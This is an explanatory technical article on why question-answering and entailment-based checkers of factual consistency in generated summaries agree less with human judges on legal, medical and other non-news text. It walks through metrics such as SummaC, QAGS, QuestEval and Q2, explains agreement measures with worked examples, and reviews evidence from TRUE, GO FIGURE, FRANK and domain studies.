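# Why question-answering and entailment checks of factual consistency agree less with people outside news text

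## How the two kinds of checker score a text, and how agreement with people is measured

Programs that summarise documents write fluently but sometimes include claims the document doesn't support. A summary may get a person's age wrong, swap the winner and loser of a match, or add a date that the article never gives. Checking every summary by hand is slow and costly, so researchers have built automatic factuality metrics, or checkers, which score how well a source supports a generated text. They developed two families of checker between about 2020 and 2022. An entailment checker relies on natural language inference (NLI), the task of predicting whether one text supports another. A question-answering checker makes questions from the generated text, finds answers in the source and compares them with the answers in the generated text. Both agree moderately well with human judges on news, but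 often poorly on medical papers, legal bills, scientific articles and meeting transcripts. Possible reasons include the data used to train the underlying models and the way researchers measure agreement.

These designs are old for the field but still in use. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) includes two entailment checkers from 2021 among its six widely used metrics and runs them as originally released. *QFS-Composer* (2026) evaluates with question-answering checkers from 2020 and 2021. *LongSumEval* (2026) uses similar checkers as baselines for a newer one, in which a large language model carries out much the same steps.

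### Support from the source and truth about the world

*TRUE* (2022), a survey that ran twelve checkers over eleven datasets, counts a text as factually consistent if all its factual information agrees with the source. Many papers call this property faithfulness. The definition does not take facts from outside the source into account. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, give the example of a BBC article about the Conservative candidate for mayor of London that never mentions the year of the election. One summariser added "2016", which was correct but still makes the summary inconsistent because the article does not confirm it.

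Maynez and colleagues distinguish intrinsic errors, which misrepresent material in the source, from extrinsic additions, which the source does not contain. More than 90% of the additions in their sample were false, so for the summarisers of that time it made little difference whether a judge also penalised the true ones. Maynez and colleagues would accept a true addition that improves the summary, whereas the definition in *TRUE* does not allow it. They also found that the summarisers with the most prior training produced the largest share of true additions, so the two rules should disagree more often as summarisers improve.

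### Entailment checkers

An NLI model reads two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the premise entails (supports) the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither, which is called neutral. The three probabilities add up to one. The simplest checker gives the model the whole source as the premise and the whole summary as the hypothesis, and uses the entailment probability as the score. *TRUE* includes a checker of this kind built on T5-11B, a language model with eleven billion parameters.

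*QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives a toy example that is short enough to work through with both kinds of checker. The source reads "The Knicks beat the Rockets. The fans were excited." The summary reads "The Knicks beat the Bucks." A decent NLI model should have no trouble processing a source this short all at once. Longer sources are harder because the models were trained on short pairs of texts. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) shows a three-sentence summary whose last sentence has no support in the document. A competitive NLI model, given the full document and summary together, still assigned an entailment probability of 0.91.

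Their remedy was to cut both texts into sentences and score every pair. In the toy case there are two pairs. Against "The Knicks beat the Rockets", the summary sentence gets 0.90 for contradiction, 0.07 for neutral and 0.03 for entailment. Against the sentence about the fans it gets 0.02, 0.90 and 0.08. The checker keeps the highest entailment probability, 0.08, and so gives the summary a low score, as it should. (The 0.08 comes from the irrelevant sentence, and the very confident contradiction next door plays no part in the score. Laban and colleagues tried adding the contradiction probability, and their best checker did not improve.)

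With several summary sentences there is one more step. These are the entailment probabilities for the SummaC example that had fooled the model at document level:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
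| Highest in column | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

SummaC-ZS (for "zero-shot", because its scoring rule needs no training of its own) takes the highest number in each column and then the mean of those. If $E_{ij}$ is the probability that source sentence $i$ entails summary sentence $j$, and the summary has $N$ sentences, then

$$\text{SummaC-ZS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max_i E_{ij},$$

which comes to 0.67 here. Without the third sentence the score would be 0.985. The mean has a side effect: one unsupported sentence costs a three-sentence summary a third of its score, but a fifteen-sentence summary with the same single error would still get about 0.92. *TRUE* suggests taking the minimum instead, at the price of rejecting more sound texts.

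The maximum has a weakness too, because a single stray high number in a column gives a sentence a high score, and NLI models do produce stray numbers. SummaC-Conv therefore uses the whole column, sorting the probabilities into bins and counting how many fall in each. With five bins, the first column above becomes the counts 2, 0, 1, 0, 1, and the third column, for the unsupported sentence, becomes 4, 0, 0, 0, 0. A small layer multiplies each count by a learned weight and adds up the results to score the sentence, and the checker then averages the sentence scores. The real version has 50 bins and learns its weights from 10,000 examples in the training part of FactCC, a dataset whose builders made inconsistent summaries by altering sound ones according to fixed rules. Because the counts grow with the number of source sentences, weights that suit a news story of 30 sentences may not suit a paper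 of 300.

The NLI models in these checkers were trained on three datasets, none of which contains summaries of documents. MNLI is a large collection of sentence pairs that crowd workers wrote and labelled. VitaminC comes from edits to Wikipedia. Annotators took a sentence before and after a factual revision and wrote claims that one version supports and the other refutes, so a model has to notice small differences. ANLI consists of adversarial examples, which people wrote to make models fail. The default SummaC model was trained on MNLI and VitaminC, and the model in *TRUE* was trained on ANLI.

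### Question-answering checkers

Question-answering checkers have more parts than entailment checkers. Suppose a summary says the Knicks beat the Bucks, but the source says they beat the Rockets. The checker picks a phrase from the summary, "the Bucks", and a question-generation model writes a question with that answer, "Who did the Knicks beat?" A question-answering model then looks for the answer in the source and returns "the Rockets". In the version by Fabbri and colleagues, comparing the two phrases gives a score of 0.20. The summary's score is the average over all the questions.

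The same summary also allows a second question. If "the Knicks" is the chosen answer, the question becomes "Who beat the Bucks?", which the source cannot answer because it never mentions the Bucks. A model that must return something may well return "the Knicks", a perfect match that raises the average to 0.60 for a summary that is wrong. If the model can instead report that the question has no answer, and the checker counts this as zero, the average is 0.10. Fabbri and colleagues use this penalty. They also discard any question that the model cannot answer even from the summary, because such a question is probably malformed. Removing both rules lowered their checker's balanced accuracy (defined below) on news summaries from 77.5% to 67.4%.

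Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, introduced an early checker of this kind, QAGS. It takes ten names and noun phrases from the summary, generates up to a hundred questions, filters them and keeps the twenty most probable. (Names are a natural choice in news. Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024), in *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics*, point out that tools for recognising the important entities may not exist in niche domains.) QAGS answers each question twice, once from the source and once from the summary, and computes

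$$\text{QAGS} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} F_1\!\left(a_k^{\text{source}},\, a_k^{\text{summary}}\right),$$

where $K$ is the number of questions and $F_1$ measures how many words two answers share. It is the harmonic mean of two fractions: the share of the first answer's words that occur in the second, and the reverse. "Sinfield" against "Kevin Sinfield" gets 0.67. Two answers with no word in common get 0 even when they mean the same thing.

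Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, kept this score, which they call precision, and joined it to a second one, recall. For recall, the questions come from the source and the checker tests whether the summary can answer them. Each question $q$ contributes one minus the probability that it is unanswerable from the summary, and a weight $W(q)$ reflects how important the question is:

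$$\text{Recall} = \frac{\sum_q W(q)\,\bigl(1 - P(\text{unanswerable}\mid \text{summary}, q)\bigr)}{\sum_q W(q)}.$$

The final QuestEval score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. This makes sense for judging summaries in general, but it makes the score a less clear measure of consistency. A summary with no errors (precision 1.0) that covers little of its source (recall 0.2) scores 0.33, while one that is half wrong and covers half the source scores 0.50. In Scialom and colleagues' experiments on news summaries, precision alone correlated better with people's ratings of consistency than the combined score did (0.47 against 0.42).

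The word-matching step is the other weak point. Scialom and colleagues note that "ACL" and "Association for Computational Linguistics" get an $F_1$ of 0. In *Q2*, Honovich, Choshen and colleagues checked the replies of dialogue systems against Wikipedia and used an NLI model to compare answers. Identical answers score 1. Otherwise the model takes the question followed by the source's answer as premise, and the question followed by the reply's answer as hypothesis. The score is 1 for entailment, 0 for contradiction and the $F_1$ overlap for neutral. "LA" and "Los Angeles" can therefore match. If no valid question survives the filters, Q2 falls back on a plain entailment check of the whole reply, so the two kinds of checker overlap. QAFactEval compares answers with LERC, a model trained on 40,000 human judgements of whether a machine's answer to a question was right.

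Question-answering checkers are trained largely on two datasets. SQuAD contains questions about Wikipedia articles, and its second version adds questions that have no answer. NewsQA contains questions that crowd workers wrote about CNN articles. QAGS uses a question generator trained on NewsQA and an answering model trained on SQuAD. QuestEval uses both datasets to train both models, and QAFactEval's question generator was trained on a dataset derived from SQuAD.

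### What people are asked to judge

Researchers evaluate all of these checkers against human judgments, which they collect in several ways. Wang and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, paying a dollar per summary. Each worker saw the whole article and one summary sentence at a time, and decided whether the sentence was consistent with the article. Three workers judged each summary, and its score was the share of its sentences that a majority marked consistent. The workers often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.51 on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail stories and 0.34 on XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries.

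Specialist text needs readers who know the field, so Ramprasad, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains*, recruited two linguists for news, two attorneys for legal bills and two doctors for medical papers. They averaged the proportion of sentences that each reader marked as inconsistent. Other datasets use a scale from 1 to 5. Benchmarks that pool several datasets have to convert these ratings to yes or no, and they usually do so strictly. For example, Laban and colleagues label a summary rated from 1 to 5 as consistent only if every judge gave it a 5.

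### Measuring agreement

To illustrate the common measures of agreement, suppose five judges rate each of six summaries from 1 to 5, and a summary counts as consistent if its average rating is 4 or more.

| Summary | Average human rating | Human label | Checker's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | consistent | 0.90 |
| B | 4.8 | consistent | 0.55 |
| C | 4.2 | consistent | 0.80 |
| D | 3.4 | inconsistent | 0.60 |
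| E | 2.6 | inconsistent | 0.30 |
| F | 1.4 | inconsistent | 0.20 |

Spearman correlation compares the two rankings and ignores the size of the scores. People rank the summaries A, B, C, D, E, F, and the checker ranks them A, C, D, B, E, F. B is two places off, and C and D are one place off each. With $d$ for the difference in rank and $n$ for the number of summaries,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6\,(4+1+1)}{6 \times 35} = 0.83.$$

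It runs from -1 (opposite rankings) through 0 (no relation) to 1. The Pearson correlation, which QAGS and QuestEval report, uses the scores themselves and would be 0.87 here. Both depend on how often and how widely the human scores vary, so a set of summaries with hardly any errors can produce a low correlation whichever checker is used.

ROC AUC needs only the yes-or-no labels. It is the chance that a consistent summary, picked at random, has a higher score than an inconsistent one. There are nine such pairs in the table, and the checker orders eight of them correctly, failing only on B against D, so the ROC AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5. *TRUE* recommends this measure over correlation because it concerns decisions about single texts and needs no cut-off. (*TRUE* multiplies it by 100, as many papers do.)

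Balanced accuracy does need a threshold, a score above which the checker labels a text consistent. It is the average of the share of consistent texts that the checker labels correctly and the share of inconsistent texts that it labels correctly. With a threshold of 0.5, all three consistent summaries pass, but so does D, which is inconsistent, so balanced accuracy is (3/3 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. With a threshold of 0.85, only A passes, and balanced accuracy drops to (1/3 + 3/3)/2 = 0.67. Laban and colleagues chose this measure because the share of consistent summaries in their six datasets ranges from under 7% to about 91%. On the dataset with the highest share, a program that labelled everything consistent would be right about 91% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

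The measures can give very different results when a checker is used on a new kind of text. Suppose it gives six legal summaries exactly half the scores in the table, from 0.45 down to 0.10, while the human ratings stay the same. The ranking has not changed, so Spearman correlation is still 0.83 and ROC AUC is still 0.89. But every score is now below the threshold of 0.5, so the checker rejects all six summaries and balanced accuracy falls to 0.50, the same as guessing. Laban and colleagues avoid this by setting aside part of each dataset and using it to choose that dataset's threshold. This is a fair way to compare checkers, but it requires human labels for the new texts, which people who use automatic checkers often do not have.

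Dai and colleagues distinguish two ways of computing the correlation. The system-level correlation averages each summariser's scores and then correlates the averages. The summary-level correlation compares different systems' summaries of one source and then averages over the sources. It is much easier for a checker to do well at the system level, because errors on single texts cancel out in the averages. Honovich and colleagues simulated dialogue systems with between 5% and 25% inconsistent replies, and Q2 ranked those systems almost perfectly, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.98. With a threshold of 0.5, Q2 classified 77.3% of single replies from the same collection correctly. A checker can therefore identify which of two systems makes more errors and still be unreliable at detecting whether a given summary contains one.

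### What a domain is

Text outside news differs from news in several ways at once. Plank (2016), in *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP*, observes that researchers do not agree on what a domain is. Some mean vocabulary, and others mean style, genre and medium. She proposes treating texts as points in a space whose many dimensions include topic, genre, and the writer's age and social background, and a domain as a region of that space. *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP* (2020) adopts her idea and proposes replacing the word "domain" with "variety". For factual consistency, the properties that plausibly matter are vocabulary, the lengths of the source and summary, how much the summary rewords its source (abstractive) or copies from it (extractive), and which people or programs wrote the summaries.

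*Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini, 2024) measures several of these for seven sets of machine-written summaries. Coverage is the share of a summary made up of fragments from the source, so low coverage means more rewording. Tokens are words or pieces of words.

| Dataset | Kind of text | Source length (tokens) | Sentences per summary | Coverage |
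|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | news | 361 | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | news | 519 | 2.7 | 0.80 |
| MultiNews | several news articles at once | 669 | 6.8 | 0.82 |
| QMSum | meetings | 1,139 | 3.0 | 0.69 |
| GovReport | government reports | 2,008 | 15.1 | 0.86 |
| ArXiv | scientific papers | 4,407 | 6.2 | 0.89 |
| ChemSumm | chemistry papers | 4,612 | 7.4 | 0.91 |

The sources outside news are two to thirteen times as long as a typical news story, but the summaries of papers and reports copy more of their sources' wording than the news summaries do. If rewording were the only difficulty, chemistry papers should be easier for a checker than BBC articles. The summarisers also differ, with GPT-3.5 and two smaller models writing the meeting summaries and two other systems writing the chemistry summaries. A gap in agreement between XSum and ChemSumm could therefore come from the chemistry,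 the length, the style of the summaries or the programs that wrote them.

Agreement with people also varies within news. Wang and colleagues found that QAGS had a Pearson correlation with human judgement of 0.55 on CNN and Daily Mail summaries but only 0.17 on XSum. When they retrained the question generator on SQuAD's Wikipedia articles instead of NewsQA's CNN articles, the correlations fell only slightly, to 0.52 and 0.15. The correlation therefore differed far more between the two news datasets than between the two sources of training data. This comparison is rough, because the human judges also agreed with one another less on XSum.

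## The evidence that the checkers work across tasks

*TRUE* runs the same checkers on datasets from four different tasks. It is the best evidence against the possibility, suggested by the gap between CNN and BBC summaries, that a checker's agreement with people depends mostly on the dataset.

Five of the eleven datasets contain news summaries. Three contain dialogues in which a system answers a user and should stick to a passage supplied with the conversation. Two are for fact verification, where people judge a short claim against evidence. The last, PAWS, is a paraphrase dataset that pairs sentences sharing almost all their words. For example, a sentence in which Tommy Lee produces the tracks and Michael Beinhorn plays the drums may be paired with one that reverses the roles, and the first then serves as the source for the second.

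### Results on eleven datasets

The table gives the ROC AUC, out of 100, of the three best checkers. The last column gives a simple word-overlap score, the same $F_1$ that QAGS uses to compare answers. T5-11B is the entailment checker trained on ANLI.

| Dataset | Task | T5-11B | SummaC-ZS | Q2 | Shared words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRANK | summaries | 89.4 | 89.1 | 87.8 | 76.1 |
| SummEval | summaries | 80.5 | 81.7 | 78.8 | 61.4 |
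| MNBM | summaries | 77.9 | 71.3 | 68.7 | 46.2 |
| QAGS-C | summaries | 82.1 | 80.9 | 83.5 | 63.8 |
| QAGS-X | summaries | 83.8 | 78.1 | 70.9 | 51.1 |
| BEGIN | dialogue | 82.6 | 82.0 | 79.7 | 86.4 |
| Q2 replies | dialogue | 72.7 | 77.4 | 80.9 | 65.9 |
| DialFact | dialogue | 77.7 | 84.1 | 86.1 | 72.3 |
| PAWS | paraphrase | 86.4 | 88.2 | 89.7 | 51.1 |
| FEVER | fact verification | 93.2 | 93.2 | 88.4 | 51.8 |
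| VitaminC | fact verification | 88.3 | 97.9 | 81.4 | 61.4 |
| Average without the last two | | 81.5 | 81.4 | 80.7 | 63.8 |

(The averages leave out FEVER and VitaminC because SummaC's NLI model had already seen VitaminC in training, and VitaminC contains reworked FEVER examples.)

On average, T5-11B, SummaC-ZS and Q2 each rank a consistent text above an inconsistent one about four times in five. The next best checker, BARTScore, which uses the probability a language model assigns to the text given the source, averages 72.2. The order among the top three means little because their confidence intervals overlap. Steen, Opitz and colleagues (2023), in *With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness*, resampled the data and got 95% intervals for the averages of 80.6 to 82.4 for T5-11B, 80.4 to 82.3 for SummaC-ZS and 79.7 to 81.7 for Q2.

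The choice of checker matters more on single datasets. T5-11B beat Q2 by 13 points on the BBC summaries in QAGS-X, and Q2 beat T5-11B by 8 points on the dialogue replies in DialFact. Averaging the scores of all three checkers for each text gave 86.0, which is 4.5 points above the best single checker. Q2 reached 84.9 when paired with SummaC-ZS and 84.7 when paired with T5-11B. The two entailment checkers together reached 83.8, so most of the gain seems to come from averaging any two decent checkers, and perhaps a point from combining question answering with entailment. Fabbri and colleagues also found that a question-answering score and an entailment score worked better together than separately on the six datasets that Laban and colleagues had assembled.

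*TRUE* recommends both families as a starting point because the same few checkers outperformed the others on nearly every task without special preparation. It advises anyone who develops a text generator and cares about consistency to use both families, preferably combined, and anyone who proposes a new checker to compare it with them.

The entailment checker built on T5-11B averaged 4.7 points more than the same checker built on a smaller T5. But Steen and colleagues found an approach that takes less compute, starting from an NLI model with 350 million parameters, about a thirtieth of the size of T5-11B. It averaged 79.8, and three changes raised this to 83.2. They subtracted the contradiction probability from the entailment probability, averaged 15 runs of the model with random parts switched off, and trained it further on ANLI examples to which they had added chatty phrases that do not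 affect the label.

Most of that gain came from dialogue. Suppose the source compares American pancakes to Scotch pancakes, and a reply says that the speaker loves American pancakes and then repeats the comparison. People ignore the personal remark and call the reply consistent, but an NLI model scores it lower because the source doesn't support the remark. On the Q2 replies, T5-11B's scores tended to be lower when a reply contained the word "I" (a rank correlation of -0.40), while the human labels were almost unrelated to it (-0.03). After the three changes, the small model scored 92.5 on DialFact, against 77.7 for T5-11B. So a fairly simple change can reduce at least one of the differences between tasks.

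Two of the high scores in the table are somewhat suspect. BEGIN is the only dataset where counting shared words scores above 80, and there it beats all three of the best checkers. Average word overlap with the source is 0.55 for BEGIN's consistent replies and 0.21 for its inconsistent ones, a far larger difference than in any other dataset.

The other is FRANK, which pools summaries of CNN and Daily Mail stories with summaries of BBC stories. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021) reports errors in 43% of the CNN and Daily Mail summaries and 92% of the BBC summaries. If the two kinds were equally common, a checker that gave every CNN or Daily Mail summary one high score and every BBC summary one low score would reach a ROC AUC of about 78 without comparing any summary with its source. The three best checkers score well above that, but a score of 89 on FRANK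 is less impressive than it looks.

### Wrong labels and long sources

Some of the checkers' apparent mistakes are mistakes in the human labels. *TRUE* reports a rereading of 80 texts that all three of the best checkers got wrong, which found that 35 had the wrong label. Among 100 texts that only one or two of the three got right, 27 had the wrong label, as did 10 of 100 texts drawn at random. The paper concludes that wrong labels are typical of hard texts and not of the datasets in general. But part of the difference comes from selecting texts by checker failure, because a checker that judges a mislabeled text correctly is counted as wrong.

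A rate of 10% is still enough to matter. Let $a$ be the share of "consistent" labels that are wrong and $b$ the share of "inconsistent" labels that are wrong. If the mistakes fall at random,

$$\text{measured AUC} = 0.5 + (1 - a - b)\,(\text{true AUC} - 0.5).$$

With $a$ and $b$ both at 0.1, a checker with a true ROC AUC of 0.89 would have a measured one of about 0.81, roughly the same as the best three checkers. Real mistakes are probably more common on ambiguous texts, which the checkers give middling scores anyway, and that would make the drop smaller.

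Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) later found more wrong labels in the same datasets. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, they had four large language models label 160 texts from each of four of these datasets. Two of the researchers then judged every text where the models' combined verdict differed from the original label, without seeing the label or the verdict. They judged the original labels wrong for 21.2% of the texts from BEGIN, 16.9% from MNBM, 8.1% from VitaminC and 6.2% from PAWS. They did not recheck texts where the models agreed with the label, so the true rates could be higher.

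Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, examined cases in SummEval and QAGS-C where two language models agreed with each other but not with the label. Two human adjudicators sided with the models in 87% of these cases in SummEval and 71% in QAGS-C. This is weaker evidence, because the adjudicators could read the models' reasons while deciding.

*TRUE* also reports a weakness with long sources. It pooled all the datasets except VitaminC, sorted the texts into six groups by source length, and sampled 1,000 from each. The three best checkers all did steadily worse once sources passed 200 tokens, even SummaC-ZS, which scores sentence by sentence. But T5-11B and Q2 still scored above 82.5 on sources of more than 500 tokens.

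Both halves of that result are hard to interpret because source length and task vary together in these data. The longest source in any of the dialogue or paraphrase datasets has 174 tokens, and the longest in FEVER has 286. Every longer source is paired with a news summary, so the decline could come from length or from the switch from single claims and replies to summaries. The respectable scores on the longest sources are also doubtful evidence about long documents, because sources of more than 540 tokens come only from FRANK and MNBM, and all three checkers score higher on FRANK than on any other news dataset.

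In 21 of the 180 failures that the researchers reread, the checkers had missed a small inconsistency in an otherwise sound text. In one summary, the French politician François Fillon acknowledges that police questioned him and his wife over claims that she "worked illegally", but the source mentions claims that she was paid for fake work. Most of Q2's questions about this summary have the same answer in both texts, so the summary's average score stays high.

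### Errors inserted on purpose

*GO FIGURE* (Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues, 2020) avoids doubtful labels by adding errors to sound summaries, so the number of errors is known in advance. It uses 500 human-written summaries from each of three collections: BBC stories, CNN and Daily Mail stories, and SAMSum, a set of conversations that linguists made up. It sets five conditions for a good checker: its scores should lie between those of an unrelated summary and a correct one, fall as errors increase, do so for different types of error, do so in different domains, and agree with human judgement.

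A program inserted up to three errors into each summary. Some were errors in names or pronouns, such as one person's name in place of another's. The rest negated a verb or replaced an adjective with its opposite. Gabriel and colleagues tested ten scores, among them FEQA, a question-answering checker that takes its questions from the summary as QAGS does. They tested no entailment checkers. These are FEQA's average scores:

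| Summaries | Undamaged | Up to 1 name or pronoun error | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 3 errors of other types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | 27.9 | 23.2 | 20.1 | 15.8 | 26.1 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 37.6 | 33.4 | 28.5 | 25.1 | 35.6 |
| SAMSum | 55.4 | 45.3 | 37.0 | 29.6 | 52.3 |

FEQA's score falls with every added error in all three collections, and the proportional drop is slightly larger on conversations (47%) than on BBC news (43%). In this test, a question-answering checker also works on text that is neither news nor an encyclopedia. However, its score falls much less for a negated verb or a reversed adjective than for a wrong name. Some measures of word overlap did even worse. ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share, rose slightly as the program inserted non-name errors into the BBC summaries.

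Gabriel and colleagues report correlations close to -1 between the number of planted errors and FEQA's average score. Each correlation rests on three averages, so it shows little beyond a steady decline. They also had people count the errors in 250 machine-written summaries of BBC stories and 250 of SAMSum conversations. A good checker's scores should correlate clearly and negatively with these counts. FEQA's correlation was 0.04 on the BBC summaries and -0.03 on the conversations, and the strongest negative correlation among the ten scores was -0.17, on the BBC summaries. The human counts were not very reliable, since three annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.32 on a trial batch. Comparing these correlations with the ROC AUCs in *TRUE* is also risky, because the two measures can diverge when most summaries contain errors. Even so, sensitivity to planted errors did not lead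 to agreement with people about the errors summarisers actually make.

In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn correct answers to questions into four progressively worse versions, then tested whether newer checkers ranked them in the right order. A checker that splits an answer into separate claims and tests each one tracked the decline better than a language model asked for an overall verdict. From their survey of earlier tests, including *TRUE* and GO FIGURE, they conclude that no checker has yet proved robust, general and efficient across tasks and domains.

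### Where the source texts come from

*TRUE* tests checkers on summaries, replies, claims and paraphrases. The texts that the checkers compare these against vary much less.

| Dataset | Source text | Median source length (tokens) | Number of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRANK | CNN, Daily Mail and BBC news | 550 | 671 |
| SummEval | CNN and Daily Mail news | 367 | 1,600 |
| MNBM | BBC news | 287 | 2,500 |
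| QAGS-C | CNN and Daily Mail news | 325 | 235 |
| QAGS-X | BBC news | 339 | 239 |
| BEGIN | Wikipedia | 23 | 836 |
| Q2 replies | Wikipedia | 21 | 1,088 |
| DialFact | Wikipedia | 22 | 8,689 |
| PAWS | Wikipedia | 21 | 8,000 |
| FEVER | Wikipedia | 44 | 18,209 |
| VitaminC | Wikipedia | 26 | 63,054 |

Every source is either a news story or a piece of Wikipedia, and the Wikipedia pieces are typically a sentence or two. No dataset contains a contract, a clinical trial, a scientific article or a meeting transcript. VitaminC comes closest to specialist text because it includes Wikipedia's articles on COVID-19, added in May 2020 (*Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, 2021). These contain some medical vocabulary, but in short sentences written for general readers. The six datasets of Laban and colleagues, on which their best checker reached a balanced accuracy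 of 74.4%, are narrower, since all consist of CNN, Daily Mail or BBC summaries. Laban and colleagues acknowledge this and name legal and scholarly text as places to test next.

The checkers had also learned from similar text. About half of the training examples in ANLI (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019, *Adversarial NLI*) use passages from Wikipedia, and the rest include news. Honovich and colleagues trained the original question models in Q2 on SQuAD, which also uses Wikipedia passages. When T5-11B or Q2 does well on dialogue, it is therefore doing a new task with a familiar kind of source text.

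*TRUE* is therefore much better evidence that a checker can move from summaries to replies or claims than that it can move from news to medical papers or legal bills, where other studies report much weaker correlations with human judgement. BEGIN suggests how much the choice of sources can matter even within one task. *TRUE* uses an early version with replies based only on Wikipedia passages. Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021) expanded it to about 12,000 replies in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, adding conversations about films and conversations that draw on Wikipedia, Reddit and news articles. On the larger version, all the checkers tested relied heavily on superficial cues and did substantially worse when the source was longer.

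## The evidence that agreement falls outside news

Ramprasad and colleagues compared news with specialist text most directly. They ran four of the checkers described above on summaries of news stories, US bills and medical papers, using the same procedure for all three.

### News, bills and medical papers

The news stories came from the CNN, Daily Mail and BBC collections, the bills from BillSum, a dataset of US legislation, and the papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The researchers kept only documents under 4,096 tokens, because the summarisers could not process longer ones. That left about 22,000 news stories and 3,000 bills but only about 200 papers. They drew 50 documents at random from each domain. Two language models, GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XL, each summarised every document using the same short prompt, producing 100 summaries per domain.

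The linguists, attorneys and doctors then marked every summary sentence that contained information the source neither gives nor readily implies. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the share of marked sentences and each checker's score. (A good checker's score should fall as the share of bad sentences rises, so the researchers evidently reversed the sign. A positive number here means agreement.)

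| Checker | Kind | News | Bills | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | question answering | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| QuestEval | question answering | 0.45 | 0.15 | -0.03 |
| SummaC-ZS | entailment | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| SummaC-Conv | entailment | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

The correlations on bills are between a third and a half of those on news, and the correlations on medical papers are close to zero. The best question-answering checker and the best entailment checker are within 0.03 of each other in every column, so a flaw in only one of the designs is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

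The summarisers made more mistakes on news than on the specialist texts, with 0.44 inconsistent sentences per summary, compared with 0.38 for bills and 0.16 for PubMed papers. Ramprasad and colleagues warn that the PubMed summaries had too few errors for a reliable test. At 0.16 per summary, 100 summaries contain about 16 inconsistent sentences out of 400, and human raters give most of the summaries the same perfect score. The near-zero correlations on PubMed are therefore weak evidence that the checkers fail on medical text.

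The result on bills is firmer. Errors were almost as common there as in news, so a shortage of errors cannot explain why the correlations were half the size. But the attorneys who read the bills agreed with each other less than the linguists who read the news. On whether a summary contained any error, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.37 for bills and 0.56 for news. Inconsistent human scores lower every checker's correlation with them, which could explain part of the drop.

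The kinds of error differed too. In news the summarisers more often added material that isn't in the source, while in bills and papers they typically misunderstood the source. Some readers also commented on sentences that gave a misleading overall impression, for example by generalising a specific finding. Ramprasad and colleagues suspect that language models add more to news because they were trained on more of it. When the researchers gave the models only a title and asked for an overview, the output overlapped more with the real document for news stories than for bills or papers. If this is right, errors in news may also be easier for checkers to catch, since a name or date that appears nowhere in the source is a more obvious error than a misread clause.

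The summaries were also much more condensed outside news. The average news story had 26 sentences and the average bill or paper about 80, but the summaries were three or four sentences long in all three domains. Each sentence of a news summary therefore replaced about eight source sentences, and each sentence of a bill summary about 22. Dai and colleagues criticise using the same request for every domain, because it ignores what the summary is for and how long it should be. They argue that heavily condensed summaries are harder to write and to evaluate.

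### BBC and CNN summaries again

QAGS had weaker results on BBC summaries than on CNN and Daily Mail summaries, which suggested that agreement also drops outside specialist text. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* examines this gap with a larger set. Five systems wrote 1,250 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail stories, and four wrote 1,000 of BBC stories. Three crowd workers judged each sentence.

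Pooling these summaries can overstate how well a checker agrees with people, as the researchers found with FEQA. Its scores clearly correlated with the human scores across all the summaries, but hardly at all among the summaries that one system wrote for one dataset. The researchers therefore calculated partial correlations, which remove the agreement due to differences between systems and datasets.

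| Checker | Kind | Partial Pearson, CNN/Daily Mail | Partial Pearson, BBC | Spearman, CNN/Daily Mail | Spearman, BBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | entailment | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| DAE | entailment | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| QAGS | question answering | 0.13 | -0.02 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| FEQA | question answering | -0.01 | 0.02 | -0.01 | 0.07 |

(FactCC is a classifier trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles with artificial errors. DAE tests each grammatical link between words in the summary separately.)

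The researchers describe a fourfold fall in agreement for the two entailment checkers, FactCC and DAE, and the Pearson correlations in the table fall by slightly more than that. The Spearman correlation, however, drops by only a quarter for FactCC and rises for DAE. The size of the fall thus depends heavily on the measure, and the Pearson figures alone may exaggerate it. The question-answering checkers agreed weakly with people on both datasets.

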